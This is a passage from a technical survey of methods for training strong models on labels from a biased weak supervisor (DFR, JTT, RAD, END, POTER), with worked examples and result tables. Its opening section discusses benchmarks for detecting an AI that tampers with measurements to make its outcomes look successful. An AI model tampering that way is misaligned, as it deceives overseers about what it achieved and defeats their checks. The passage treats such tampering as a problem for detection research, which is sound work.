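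ACE might have more to offer when tampering never fails visibly, as Daniels and colleagues suggest. The two datasets they left out would have been a better test of this because, according to Roger and colleagues, neither contains strong evidence from failed tampering. In one, the task is to judge whether a text meets a condition, and in the other, whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests. On the programs, Roger and colleagues found that simple baselines did better than their probing methods, which left room for a different approach.

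### Why tampering is easier than a shared shortcut

The main advantage is that the user knows which way the supervisor errs. A good outcome almost always gives positive measurements, so the intended rule is the stricter of the two rules. With cows and camels, neither rule is stricter. The supervisor calls some cows on sand "camel" and some camels on grass "cow", and the two heads' disagreements don't show which head is classifying by the animal.

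When the supervisor's errors all go in one direction, the student also has fewer labels to doubt. Suppose there are 500 cows and 500 camels, and the only conflict photographs are 50 cows on sand. The supervisor calls 40 of them "camel" and makes no other mistakes. The student can accept all 460 "cow" labels and look for the 40 mistakes among the 540 "camel" labels. In the diamond dataset, a fixed supervisor would similarly narrow the search to the half of the untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive. But only a fifth of those are fake, so disagreeing at random would still make the student worse than its supervisor.

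The stories do not fit this pattern perfectly, because Roger and colleagues included some in which an outsider tampers with the measurements to make the AI look unsuccessful. A negative measurement can therefore also be wrong. The test score doesn't reflect such errors because it covers only examples where all the measurements are positive.

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post by the researchers behind the benchmark, assumes that the measurements would be sufficient if nobody tampered with them. A detector therefore doesn't have to deal with honest mistakes, of which our supervisor makes 38. The researchers also expect failed tampering to leave evidence, and measurements to agree for different reasons in fake positives than in trusted examples. A shared shortcut may provide neither clue. If several supervisors all go by the background,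 they will all give the same wrong answer for a cow on sand, for the same reason that they agree on aligned photographs.

The researchers concede that they have no precise definition of which datasets have the structure they rely on. A commenter in *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, an online discussion of the work, doubts that robust, redundant measurements are possible for most important tasks. If the commenter is right, we could learn little about supervisors in general from these datasets, even if the detection methods work well on them.

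Even without tampering, the untrusted programs and stories are harder than the trusted ones. In the diamond dataset, the trusted programs use only the 29 easy templates, while the untrusted ones also use 76 hard templates. As Daniels and colleagues point out, the heads may therefore disagree on cases where the measurements are accurate. A student of a biased supervisor would face the same risk if its trusted photographs were all clear and well lit and the rest were not.

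A limited search found no experiment in which a student trains with a penalty for agreeing with its own weak supervisor. The remedy Liu and colleagues propose, retraining on confident examples, does not use one. Anthropic, an AI company, has released a test environment for weak-to-strong research, with datasets and baselines, that might be convenient for trying the penalty. A useful test would include supervisors that follow the shortcut at rates above and below one half, and would set the required disagreement both above and below each supervisor's true error rate.

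## Retraining only the last layer of a strong model

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all try to make a network learn a second rule. But an ordinarily trained network may already have the features that rule needs and give them too little weight in its output. If so, retraining only the final layer should be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a method based on this idea, deep feature reweighting (DFR), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

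### Deep feature reweighting

Most of an image classifier's layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. DFR has two steps:

1. Train the whole network on all the labelled data in the ordinary way, without any correction for the shortcut.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the others, and fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small separate dataset with equally many examples from each group.

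In the cows and camels example, the second dataset would have as many cows on sand as on grass, and likewise for camels. The background then doesn't help the regression predict the label. Because the network produces 2,048 features and the balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 images, Kirichenko and colleagues add an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

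The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In the two right-hand columns, the first step used no examples from the minority groups. CivilComments is a set of comments from news sites. The task is to detect toxicity, and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | Ordinary training, no minority groups | DFR, no minority groups in step 1 |
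|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| CelebA (hair colour / gender) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 21.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 8.4 | 66.5 |

In 2022 these results were competitive with the best available. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group where the model currently does worst, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, but it requires a group label for every training example.

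The right-hand columns are the most relevant to a biased supervisor. A network trained only on aligned examples still learned features good enough to train a new last layer on. Weak labels on aligned examples, where the shortcut causes no errors, might therefore work almost as well as clean labels for the first step.

The examples used to retrain the last layer should be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused data that had already trained the features, DFR reached only 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. They found that a network represents minority examples it has trained on differently from fresh ones, so the new layer learns from features unlike those it will receive on new data. Someone with a few clean labels for a student should therefore use them on photographs that the student has not already seen with weak labels.

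### What the frozen features contain

Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether the networks had learned about birds by testing them on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on their version of Waterbirds scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on grey. For a network that had seen no conflict examples, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A harder case used coloured digits whose colour predicted every training label. The network got 0% on its worst group, and training a new last layer raised this to 77.3%.

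A high score after retraining doesn't prove that the first step taught the network the intended feature, because some tasks are easy enough to solve with features learned for another purpose. In one control experiment, the researchers trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits alone. They then fitted a new last layer to images that joined a digit, which was the shortcut, to a second picture, which showed the intended feature. Worst-group accuracy was 92.1% when the second picture showed clothing, but only 61.4% when it showed cars and trucks.

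Pretraining can supply such features too. On Waterbirds, a network pretrained on ImageNet and never fine-tuned on the birds reached 88.7% with a new last layer, while a network trained on Waterbirds from scratch reached only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has far more training images, training from scratch did better, reaching 85.0% against 73.1% for pretraining alone. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) studied this more widely in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* and found that the choice of pretraining strongly affects feature quality, while strong regularisation makes little difference on most benchmarks. After DFR, features from group DRO were about as good as those from ordinary training, which suggests that much of group DRO's advantage comes from the last layer.

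The 88.7% is a useful baseline for weak-to-strong training because the network needed no weak labels. Fine-tuning the features on weak labels is worthwhile only if it does better. With correct labels, fine-tuning added about 4 points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not measure how much of this gain would remain if the labels came from a biased supervisor.

One of their side experiments comes close. They reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the label was the background and the bird was the shortcut. A supervisor with s = 1 would give these same labels if the task were to identify birds. The trained network's worst-group accuracy on backgrounds was 77.4%, so in one group of conflict images it gave the bird's label 22.6% of the time, although no conflict image in its training data had that label. The network was therefore still using the birds. A new last layer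 fitted to clean bird labels could probably have recovered the intended rule, but the researchers scored this network only on backgrounds.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu et al., 2024) reports that networks also retain a shortcut in their internal representations even after learning the intended feature well, particularly when the shortcut is the simpler of the two. A new last layer can therefore pick up either feature, depending on the labels it is trained on.

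### Features that respond to both

A linear layer can ignore the background only if the network represents it separately from the animal. This is roughly true on Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's output for a bird on a background was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. But Waterbirds images are composites, and the network may separate the two less well in real photographs.

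In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in their data show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant cases do. To create the missing group, they added patches to some malignant images in the validation and test sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

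| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

DFR caught many more of the malignant cases but raised more false alarms, and average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%. Le and colleagues then examined which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, and DFR largely distinguished the two kinds. But it also kept features that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. Changing the last layer's weights cannot separate these two responses within a single feature. Le and colleagues conclude that the retrained model remains susceptible to the shortcut, but warn that the finding may not extend to other datasets and that activation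 maps can be inaccurate.

The added patches make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. If the ordinary network took a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done much worse on malignant images with patches than on those without, yet the two scores are nearly equal. After DFR, the network scored higher on both groups with patches than on both groups without. It may have been able to distinguish the added patches, which appear only on malignant images, from the real ones, which appear only on benign images. A patch would then reveal the correct label in both groups.

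Kirichenko and colleagues' own results on ImageNet also show limits. After they retrained the last layer on images that combined objects with random backgrounds, the model still named the background's class instead of the object's on 11.2% of such test images, down from 14.8%. They also retrained the last layer on images whose original textures had been replaced, to encourage classification by shape. On pictures where shape and texture conflicted, this raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the same kind of images raised it to 81.4%.

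### Which examples to use, and how much weight to give them

DFR needs to know the group of each example in the balanced set. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested how much of this information is necessary. They started with a balanced set and gradually replaced examples from the worst group with others of the same class. Across four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples gave an average of 67% of the improvement over ordinary training. On CelebA, that quarter was 23 blond men in a set of 368 pictures. On Waterbirds, results became inconsistent with fewer than about ten worst-group examples.

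Their own method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), chooses a small retraining set without group labels. The version they recommend takes unlabelled held-out examples and compares an ordinarily trained network's predictions with those of a copy saved partway through training. It then requests labels for the examples where the predictions differ most and finetunes the last layer on those. Another version selects the examples with the largest errors, which requires labels for the whole held-out set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

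| Retraining data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training with balanced classes) | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Largest errors | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Largest disagreement with the earlier copy | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Balanced groups (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Selection by disagreement came close to DFR on all four datasets while using less than 3% of the held-out labels, and sometimes as few as 20 labels. Randomly chosen examples also did surprisingly well, so careful selection accounts for only part of the gain. LaBonte and colleagues also used a separate validation set with group labels to choose the settings, though they report that SELF still works with 1% of those labels.

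Disagreement can select examples without using their labels, which helps when the labels are unreliable. A person could use it to decide which photographs to check. However, both copies of a student would have learned from the same weak labels. If the student relied on the background throughout training, the two copies might agree on most conflict photographs, and the method would then select other photographs. LaBonte and colleagues prove, in a simple linear model, that an ordinary and a regularised network disagree more on minority examples, whichever network relies more on the shortcut. Their result does not cover training labels that themselves follow the shortcut.

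Another option is to keep all the retraining data and give rare examples more weight. The usual weight is the ratio of common to rare examples, but Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too low when data are scarce. Let p be the share of the rare class, and δ the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. For an idealised model with normally distributed features and squared loss, the weight that equalises the two classes' errors is

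ρ = (1 − p)/p + [ (1 − p)/p − 1 ] × δ/(2p − δ)

With p = 0.2 and many examples per feature, δ is close to zero and the weight is 4. With one feature for every five examples, δ = 0.2 and the weight rises to 7. If δ is more than 2p, no finite weight equalises the errors. In this model, weighting works better than discarding examples from the common class, because discarding leaves fewer examples per feature.

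For real images, the formula used the number of directions that carry 99% of the variation, which was only 2 or 3, instead of the number of features. With 20 retraining examples, the heavier weight gave clearly better results for the worse class. With 1,000 examples from CelebA, the formula's weight was close to the usual ratio, and neither gave the best result. The analysis covers rare classes with correct labels. It extends in principle to rare groups, but extra weight on conflict examples has a different effect when a biased supervisor provides the labels.

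### When the supervisor labels the balanced set

Suppose the weak supervisor labels 50 aligned and 50 conflict photographs of cows and camels with its usual error rates. It mislabels 2 of the aligned photographs and labels 40 of the conflict ones by their background.

| Retraining set | Shortcut rule matches | Intended rule matches | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000, weak labels | 95.2% | 92.2% | Shortcut, by 3 points |
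| Balanced 100, weak labels | 88% | 58% | Shortcut, by 30 points |
| Balanced 100, weak labels with s = 0.2 | 58% | 88% | Intended rule, by 30 points |
| Balanced 100, clean labels | 50% | 100% | Intended rule, by 50 points |

Balancing multiplies the lead of whichever rule most conflict labels support. Having features that separate animal from background much better than its supervisor's doesn't help a strong student, because the new layer can use the cleaner background feature as easily as the cleaner animal feature. The arithmetic also agrees with Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which heads on frozen networks usually became less accurate when a biased supervisor labelled more conflict images.

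The other parts of DFR also work against the intended rule. With clean labels, the L1 penalty removes the background because the background does not predict the label. In the balanced set with weak labels, the background matches 76 more labels than it misses, and the animal only 16 more, so a strong enough penalty removes the animal first. Weighting also favors the shortcut. Giving each conflict photograph in the original set a weight of 19, the usual ratio, reproduces the shortcut's 30-point lead, and doubling the weight increases the lead to 40 points.

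Random label errors do much less harm than the supervisor's biased ones. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, randomly flipped a share of the labels in the retraining set, using features from a network trained on clean data. On Waterbirds, retraining on balanced groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% with clean labels, 89.5% with 10% of the labels flipped and 78.1% with 30%, though methods that select examples by error failed at much lower noise rates. When 30% of the labels in a balanced set are flipped at random, the intended rule still matches about 70% of them and the shortcut matches about 50%. The biased supervisor's 42 wrong labels out of 100 make the shortcut match more labels than the intended rule does.

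Stromberg and colleagues repair the labels by giving each example the majority label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. Whether this would correct a wrongly labelled cow on sand depends on its neighbours. If they are a random mix of cows from the original 1,000 photographs, about 92% are labelled "cow" and the vote corrects the error. If they are other cows on sand, 80% are labelled "camel", so the vote would leave the error in place and also change the few correct labels to "camel". The repair worked well on Waterbirds because the network's features formed tight clusters by class. The features of a student trained on biased weak labels may instead cluster by background.

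One way of balancing does favour the intended rule without clean labels, at least on paper. Someone must know the background of every photograph and form groups from the background and the weak label. In the original 1,000 photographs, the weak label contradicts the background on 48, of which 10 are conflict examples with correct labels. The balanced set contains these 48 and another 48 chosen at random from the photographs on which the two agree. The background rule therefore matches 48 of the 96 labels. The animal rule matches about 56, so it fits better even though s is 0.8.

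This works whenever the supervisor's accuracy on conflict photographs (20% here) is higher than its error rate on aligned ones (4%), which means the animal must have some influence on the supervisor's answers beyond the background's. But the margin is small, and about 40 of the 96 labels are wrong. As with DivDis, a third feature such as the time of day could easily fit the labels better than the animal does. None of these studies tried the approach with a supervisor that follows the shortcut. Until someone does, last-layer retraining is dependable only with clean labels on conflict examples.

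### How few clean labels have been enough

The successful experiments used few labels. Kirichenko and colleagues used about 500 for Waterbirds, half of them on conflict images. Le and colleagues used at most 240 for the skin lesions, and LaBonte and colleagues sometimes needed only 20. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar also used as few as 20, but they studied rare classes, with no shortcut.

These label counts cover only the new layer. In almost every case, the features below it came from fine-tuning on thousands of correct labels, and the experimenters often used more labels to choose settings. The main exception is the Waterbirds result without fine-tuning, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% with about 500 clean labels. That makes it the safest guide to what a person with a biased supervisor could expect, though the pretraining was well suited to the task.

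Finding the conflict examples may take more work than labelling them. If they make up 5% of the photographs, finding 50 by random sampling takes about 1,000 clean labels. Selecting photographs by background does not help, because 95% of the animals on sand are camels. Checking the 48 photographs on which the weak label contradicts the background would find 10 conflict examples, but only ones the supervisor had already labelled correctly. Someone who knows the shortcut would do better to take new photographs of cows on a beach.

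## Just Train Twice when the labels are wrong

In last-layer retraining, much of the work is finding conflict examples for someone to label. Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to find them automatically. A briefly trained network tends to learn the shortcut and get the conflict examples wrong, so JTT gives extra weight to examples where that network disagrees with the label. This works well when the labels are correct, but when they come from a weak supervisor, a disagreement can also mean that the label is wrong.

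### How the method works

JTT has two steps, which *Just Train Twice* describes as follows:

1. Train a first model on all the labelled data in the ordinary way, but only for T epochs (passes through the data). Collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set E.
2. Train a second model on all the data, counting each example in E λ times.

If ℓ is the loss on one example, the second model minimises

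λ × (sum of ℓ over E) + (sum of ℓ over the other examples)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. The first model's training has to stop early because a large network eventually fits every training label, which would leave E empty.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent and the settings the researchers chose. Unlike group DRO, JTT trains without group labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | T | λ |
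|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 60 | 100 |
| CelebA (hair colour / gender) | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 1 | 50 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 2 | 6 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 2 | 6 |

These results were strong in 2021, but other methods have since improved on them. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) reports better results from retraining the classifier on the group-labelled data that JTT uses only for tuning.

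On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19.1% of the set, compared with 1.2% of the training data, which implies a set of about 257 images. More than half of the remaining images were waterbirds on water, which are aligned examples. The researchers suspect these were included because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit comes from balancing the classes. At λ = 100, the error set supplies about 85% of the examples the second model sees, which is safe only if nearly all of the set's labels are correct.

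JTT also needs correct labels for tuning. The researchers chose T and λ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known groups. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 40.6%, lower than with ordinary training. The validation set can be small, though. On Waterbirds, tuning with 119 validation images gave 86.9% worst-group accuracy, but half as many gave only 76.0%.

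### Which weights help

Suppose the first model sorts the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels by background. It disagrees with 48 weak labels. Of these, 10 are correct labels on conflict photographs, which JTT is meant to find, and 38 are wrong labels on aligned photographs. The table shows how many weak labels each rule matches when these 48 photographs have weight λ. The reversed shortcut rule calls every animal on grass a camel and every animal on sand a cow.

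| Rule | Weighted matches | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut rule | 952 | 952 | 952 | 952 |
| Intended rule | 912 + 10λ | 922 | 1,012 | 1,912 |
| Reversed shortcut rule | 48λ | 48 | 480 | 4,800 |

The intended rule wins only if the weight λ is between 4 and 24. The shortcut rule wins if λ is smaller, and the 38 wrong labels on aligned photographs dominate if it is larger.

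These limits also hold for a student that can combine animal and background in any way it likes. On conflict photographs, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones when 10λ is more than 40. On aligned photographs, they do so when 912 is more than 38λ. If e is the supervisor's error rate on aligned examples, the useful range is

s/(1 − s) < λ < (1 − e)/e

| Shortcut-following rate (s) | Error rate on aligned examples (e) | Useful weights |
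|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.25 to 24 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 4 to 24 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 9 to 24 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 4 to 9 |
| 0.8 | 20% | none |
| 1.0 | any | none |

A useful weight exists only if the supervisor is right on conflict examples more often than it is wrong on aligned ones. Balancing the photographs by background and weak label, as in the discussion of last-layer retraining, has the same requirement because it amounts to setting λ to about 20. The condition fails at s = 1, where the error set contains only the 38 mislabelled aligned photographs, so giving them extra weight cannot help.

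With clean labels, e is zero and the weight has no upper limit, which explains why JTT could use weights of 100 and 50 on photographs. Using those weights on the cows and camels would train a student that reverses the shortcut. The weight of 6 from the text datasets would happen to work.

Even a weight in the useful range doesn't guarantee that the student learns the intended rule when other features are available. The earlier rule that uses only the time of day matches 940 weak labels. If 24 of those matches are in the error set, its weighted total is 916 + 24λ, which is higher than the intended rule's at every λ.

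It would be hard to choose λ with weak labels alone. Average accuracy on them favours the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy, with groups formed from the background and the weak label, is also a poor guide, because on the 48 photographs where background and weak label conflict, the intended rule matches only 10 weak labels (21%), while random guessing would match about half.

### The first model must be more biased than the supervisor

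So far the first model has followed the background. Suppose instead that the strong student recognises animals so well that it learns the intended rule even in its brief first training. It then disagrees with 78 weak labels, all of them wrong, and 40 of these are conflict photographs labelled by background. The shortcut rule now gets 912 + 40λ weighted matches, compared with 922 for the intended rule, so raising λ teaches the second model the supervisor's bias. Only a weight below 0.25 would favour the intended rule, which means discounting these 78 examples. Retraining on confident examples, the remedy of Liu and colleagues, tends to discount them too.

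Most first models will fall between these extremes. Let b be the share of conflict examples on which the first model follows the shortcut, and assume that this doesn't depend on whether the weak label is correct. On conflict examples, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones when

λ(b − s) > b + s − 1

If s is above one half, a weight greater than 1 can satisfy this only if b is larger than s, meaning that the first model follows the shortcut more often than the supervisor does. With s = 0.8, λ must be above 4 if the first model always follows the background, above 7 if it does so on 90% of conflict photographs, and above 13 if it does so on 85%.

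This requirement is awkward for weak-to-strong training, where we hope the student understands the task better than its supervisor. The better the student recognises animals in the first round, the less useful its errors are. One solution is to bias the first model on purpose. Learning from Failure, an earlier method that *Just Train Twice* uses for comparison, does this with a loss that gives more weight to examples the first model already fits well.

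Regularized annotation of domains (RAD), described in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024), uses a linear classifier to find minority examples. The classifier is fit to a frozen network's features with a strong L1 penalty. DFR uses the same penalty on balanced data to remove the shortcut, but on unbalanced data a shortcut that fits most labels tends to survive. RAD treats the classifier's errors as minority examples and gives them more weight when it fits a second linear classifier.

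The choice of penalty matters most on real data. When Stromberg and colleagues gave the first classifier an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them, worst-group accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments, but hardly changed on Waterbirds. These tests used the benchmarks' own labels, but they support the idea that a suitably biased first model finds better examples.

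Stromberg and colleagues developed RAD for cases where the group labels are unreliable. Suppose someone records the background of each photograph and gets 10% of them wrong at random. The share of apparent conflict examples rises from 5% to 14%, and only about a third of those are real. RAD avoids this problem because it doesn't need the background labels. It still needs a clean holdout set for tuning, and the researchers left the problem of wrong class labels to future work.

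### Random label noise

Two groups have tested error-based selection with wrong class labels. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) flipped a random share of the training labels and compared JTT with their own method, END (entropy-based debiasing), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*. In their paper on label spreading, Stromberg and colleagues flipped labels in the data used to retrain the last layer. They tested RAD and the version of SELF (LaBonte and colleagues) that selects the largest errors. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

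| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| SELF (largest errors) | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| SELF after label spreading | 92.7 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 82.4 |
| RAD after label spreading | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |

The first two rows are not directly comparable with the others because the last-layer methods started from features learned with clean labels. On CelebA, JTT fell from 82.2% to 15.1% at 30% noise. RAD still performed well at 10% noise but scored zero on the worst group at 20%.

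JTT failed on the majority groups as well as the minority groups. On Waterbirds with 20% noise, its average accuracy was 13.5%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the network had mostly learned to give the opposite of the correct answer. The upper limit on λ may explain this. With 20% of labels wrong in every group, any λ above 4 gives the wrong labels on aligned examples more total weight than the correct ones. Oh and colleagues followed JTT's original setup, which used a λ of 100 for Waterbirds.

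Stromberg and colleagues also describe this problem, in which mislabelled majority examples fill the error set. In 1,000 photographs with 5% conflict examples and 20% random noise, the predictions of a first model that follows the background would differ from 230 labels. Of these, 190 would be wrong labels on aligned photographs, and only 40 would belong to the correctly labelled conflict examples that the method is meant to find. A noise-resistant training loss does not help, because the predictions of a model that ignores wrong labels still differ from those labels. SELF is affected most because it keeps the examples with the highest loss, which are the most likely to be mislabelled.

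### Selecting by uncertainty

END selects the examples on which a first model is most uncertain, whether or not the model agrees with their labels. To measure uncertainty, it averages the model's predictions for each example over several snapshots from training and calculates the entropy of the average, which is highest when both answers are equally likely. The first model is trained with a noise-resistant loss and a penalty on overconfidence so that it doesn't memorise the wrong labels. END then trains a second model in the ordinary way on data with extra copies of the uncertain examples.

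Oh and colleagues support this with a theorem about a linear model whose inputs are many yes-or-no features. If label errors occur independently of the input, the most uncertain examples tend to be those that contradict the shortcut. Unlike high-loss examples, these are no more likely than others to have wrong labels. In the Waterbirds experiment with 30% noise, minority examples made up as much as 30% of the selected set, compared with 5% of the training data.

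The independence assumption fails for a supervisor that follows the shortcut. Suppose the first model can see both animal and background, and its confidence matches the proportions of the weak labels. The labels split 80 to 20 on conflict photographs, an entropy of 0.50, and 96 to 4 on aligned photographs, an entropy of 0.17. END would therefore select the 50 conflict photographs, and because 40 of them have the wrong label, giving them extra weight would favour the shortcut. JTT does better here if its first model follows the background, because the only conflict photographs in its error set are the 10 with correct labels.

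The first model may also be quite sure of its answers on conflict photographs, in which case END would miss them. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models, where errors based on spurious associations are confident and consistent enough to escape common detection methods. Uncertainty may still be useful for choosing which photographs a person should check, since the person can then correct the labels.

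Oh and colleagues also tested END on naturally noisy data, predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins from measurements made under differing experimental conditions. On one of the two datasets, the worst-group squared error was 0.860 with ordinary training, 1.196 with extra weight on the largest errors and 0.785 with END. This suggests that END's advantage is not limited to artificial label flips, although laboratory measurement error does not necessarily follow a shortcut.

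### Correcting labels from their neighbours

Stromberg and colleagues use label spreading, a vote among each example's nearest neighbours, to repair labels before they search for minority examples. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, about 80% of an example's neighbours should have the correct label, so one round of voting fixes most mistakes. They found that more noise requires more neighbours, because a local cluster of errors is less likely to distort a larger vote.

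A biased supervisor creates such clusters. If the neighbours of each photograph share both its animal and its background, spreading corrects all 38 random mistakes but also makes the 10 correct labels on conflict photographs wrong. The new labels match the background on all 1,000 photographs.

Their average accuracy rises from 92.2% to 95.0%, but the shortcut now fits the labels perfectly, so they contain no evidence against it. A first model that follows the background would have an empty error set, and JTT would reduce to ordinary training on these labels.

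The outcome is better if the feature space groups photographs by animal. If all the neighbours of a cow on sand are cows, the vote is correct as long as fewer than about 60% of them are also on sand. The 1,000 photographs contain only 25 cows on sand, so a vote among 50 neighbours would meet this condition, provided the rest are cows on grass. If the rest are camels on sand, a larger vote makes the wrong label more likely to win.

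Stromberg and colleagues' experiments used features learned from clean labels, which favoured the better outcome. The features of a student fine-tuned on biased labels may not do so. Voting would be safer with the student's features from before that fine-tuning, provided that these pretrained features separate the animals well enough.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested RAD with label spreading when random noise affected the whole training process. At 30% noise, the method reached 68.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 86.9% in the original study. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of the earlier success came from clean features.

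### Wrong labels on conflict examples only

In the same study, Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups, which may be the closest test so far of a biased supervisor. Waterbirds has only two classes, so each flipped label matches the shortcut, and the noise rate equals the shortcut-following rate s.

As Jo and colleagues raised this rate from 10% to 60%, the worst-group accuracy of RAD with label spreading fell from 88.1% to 7.5% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where they flipped labels only for blond men, it fell from 79.4% to 63.7%. They conclude that using neighbouring examples to correct labels becomes unreliable when the errors are concentrated in this way.

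The spreading step may have caused much of the damage. With s at 0.6 and no errors on aligned examples, a first model that follows the background would disagree only with correctly labelled conflict examples. Giving those examples any weight above 1.5 would then favour the intended rule. Spreading the labels first could remove those examples, because most of their minority-group neighbours have wrong labels. Running RAD without spreading on the same data would test this explanation.

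Jo and colleagues' own method, POTER, held up much better. At 60% noise it reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA, compared with 90.9% and 90.4% on the standard datasets. POTER uses features from a pretrained network that has not been fine-tuned on the task to compare each training example with clean reference examples that have the same label and come mainly from the minority groups. It gives more weight to training examples that match the reference set well. With cows and camels, POTER would compare a cow on sand labeled "camel" with real camels on grass. The cow differs from them in both animal and background, so it should get little weight.

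The 38 mislabelled aligned photographs are harder for POTER to reject. A cow on grass labelled "camel" has the same background as the reference camels, so POTER can reject it only if the pretrained features represent the animal clearly enough. The test with noise in the minority groups contained no such errors, but the test with 30% random noise did, and POTER reached 85.3% on Waterbirds in that test.

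Clean reference data also limited the harm from wrong labels in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025). The researchers randomly flipped up to 40% of the labels in the data to be reweighted, but computed the weights using a smaller, group-labelled set with no flipped labels. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and almost all the mislabelled minority examples got weights close to zero.

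None of these experiments used labels from a weaker model. Random flips are equally likely for every conflict example, but a real supervisor would probably make more mistakes when the animal is small or partly hidden. The correct labels left for JTT to find would then come mostly from easy pictures.

POTER's results also depend on having many clean labels. POTER can use 599 conflict images from the Waterbirds validation set as references, while the training set has only 240. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a pretrained network with fewer clean labels and no weak ones.

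## Retraining on confident examples and discounting doubtful weak labels

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples a first model gets wrong, and under a biased supervisor those examples often have wrong labels. The opposite approach is to drop the doubtful examples and retrain on the rest. Liu and colleagues propose such a method, and unlike most work on shortcuts, theirs includes tests with labels from biased weak models.

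The method has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the student on all the weak labels in the ordinary way, then keep a chosen share of the examples, those on which its predictions have the lowest entropy.
2. Retrain the student on the weak labels of those examples, using a loss called generalized cross-entropy.

The first step selects examples only by how confident the student is, so the selection can include examples where the student confidently rejects the weak label. The second step limits the influence of those labels.

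### Generalized cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, introduced this loss for image datasets with artificial label errors. If u is the probability the student gives to the weak label, the loss on that example is

(1 − u^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log u. At q = 1 it is 1 − u, which is equivalent to mean absolute error. Mean absolute error is robust to wrong labels, but Zhang and Sabuncu found that deep networks can perform poorly with it on difficult datasets, so they wanted a loss between the two.

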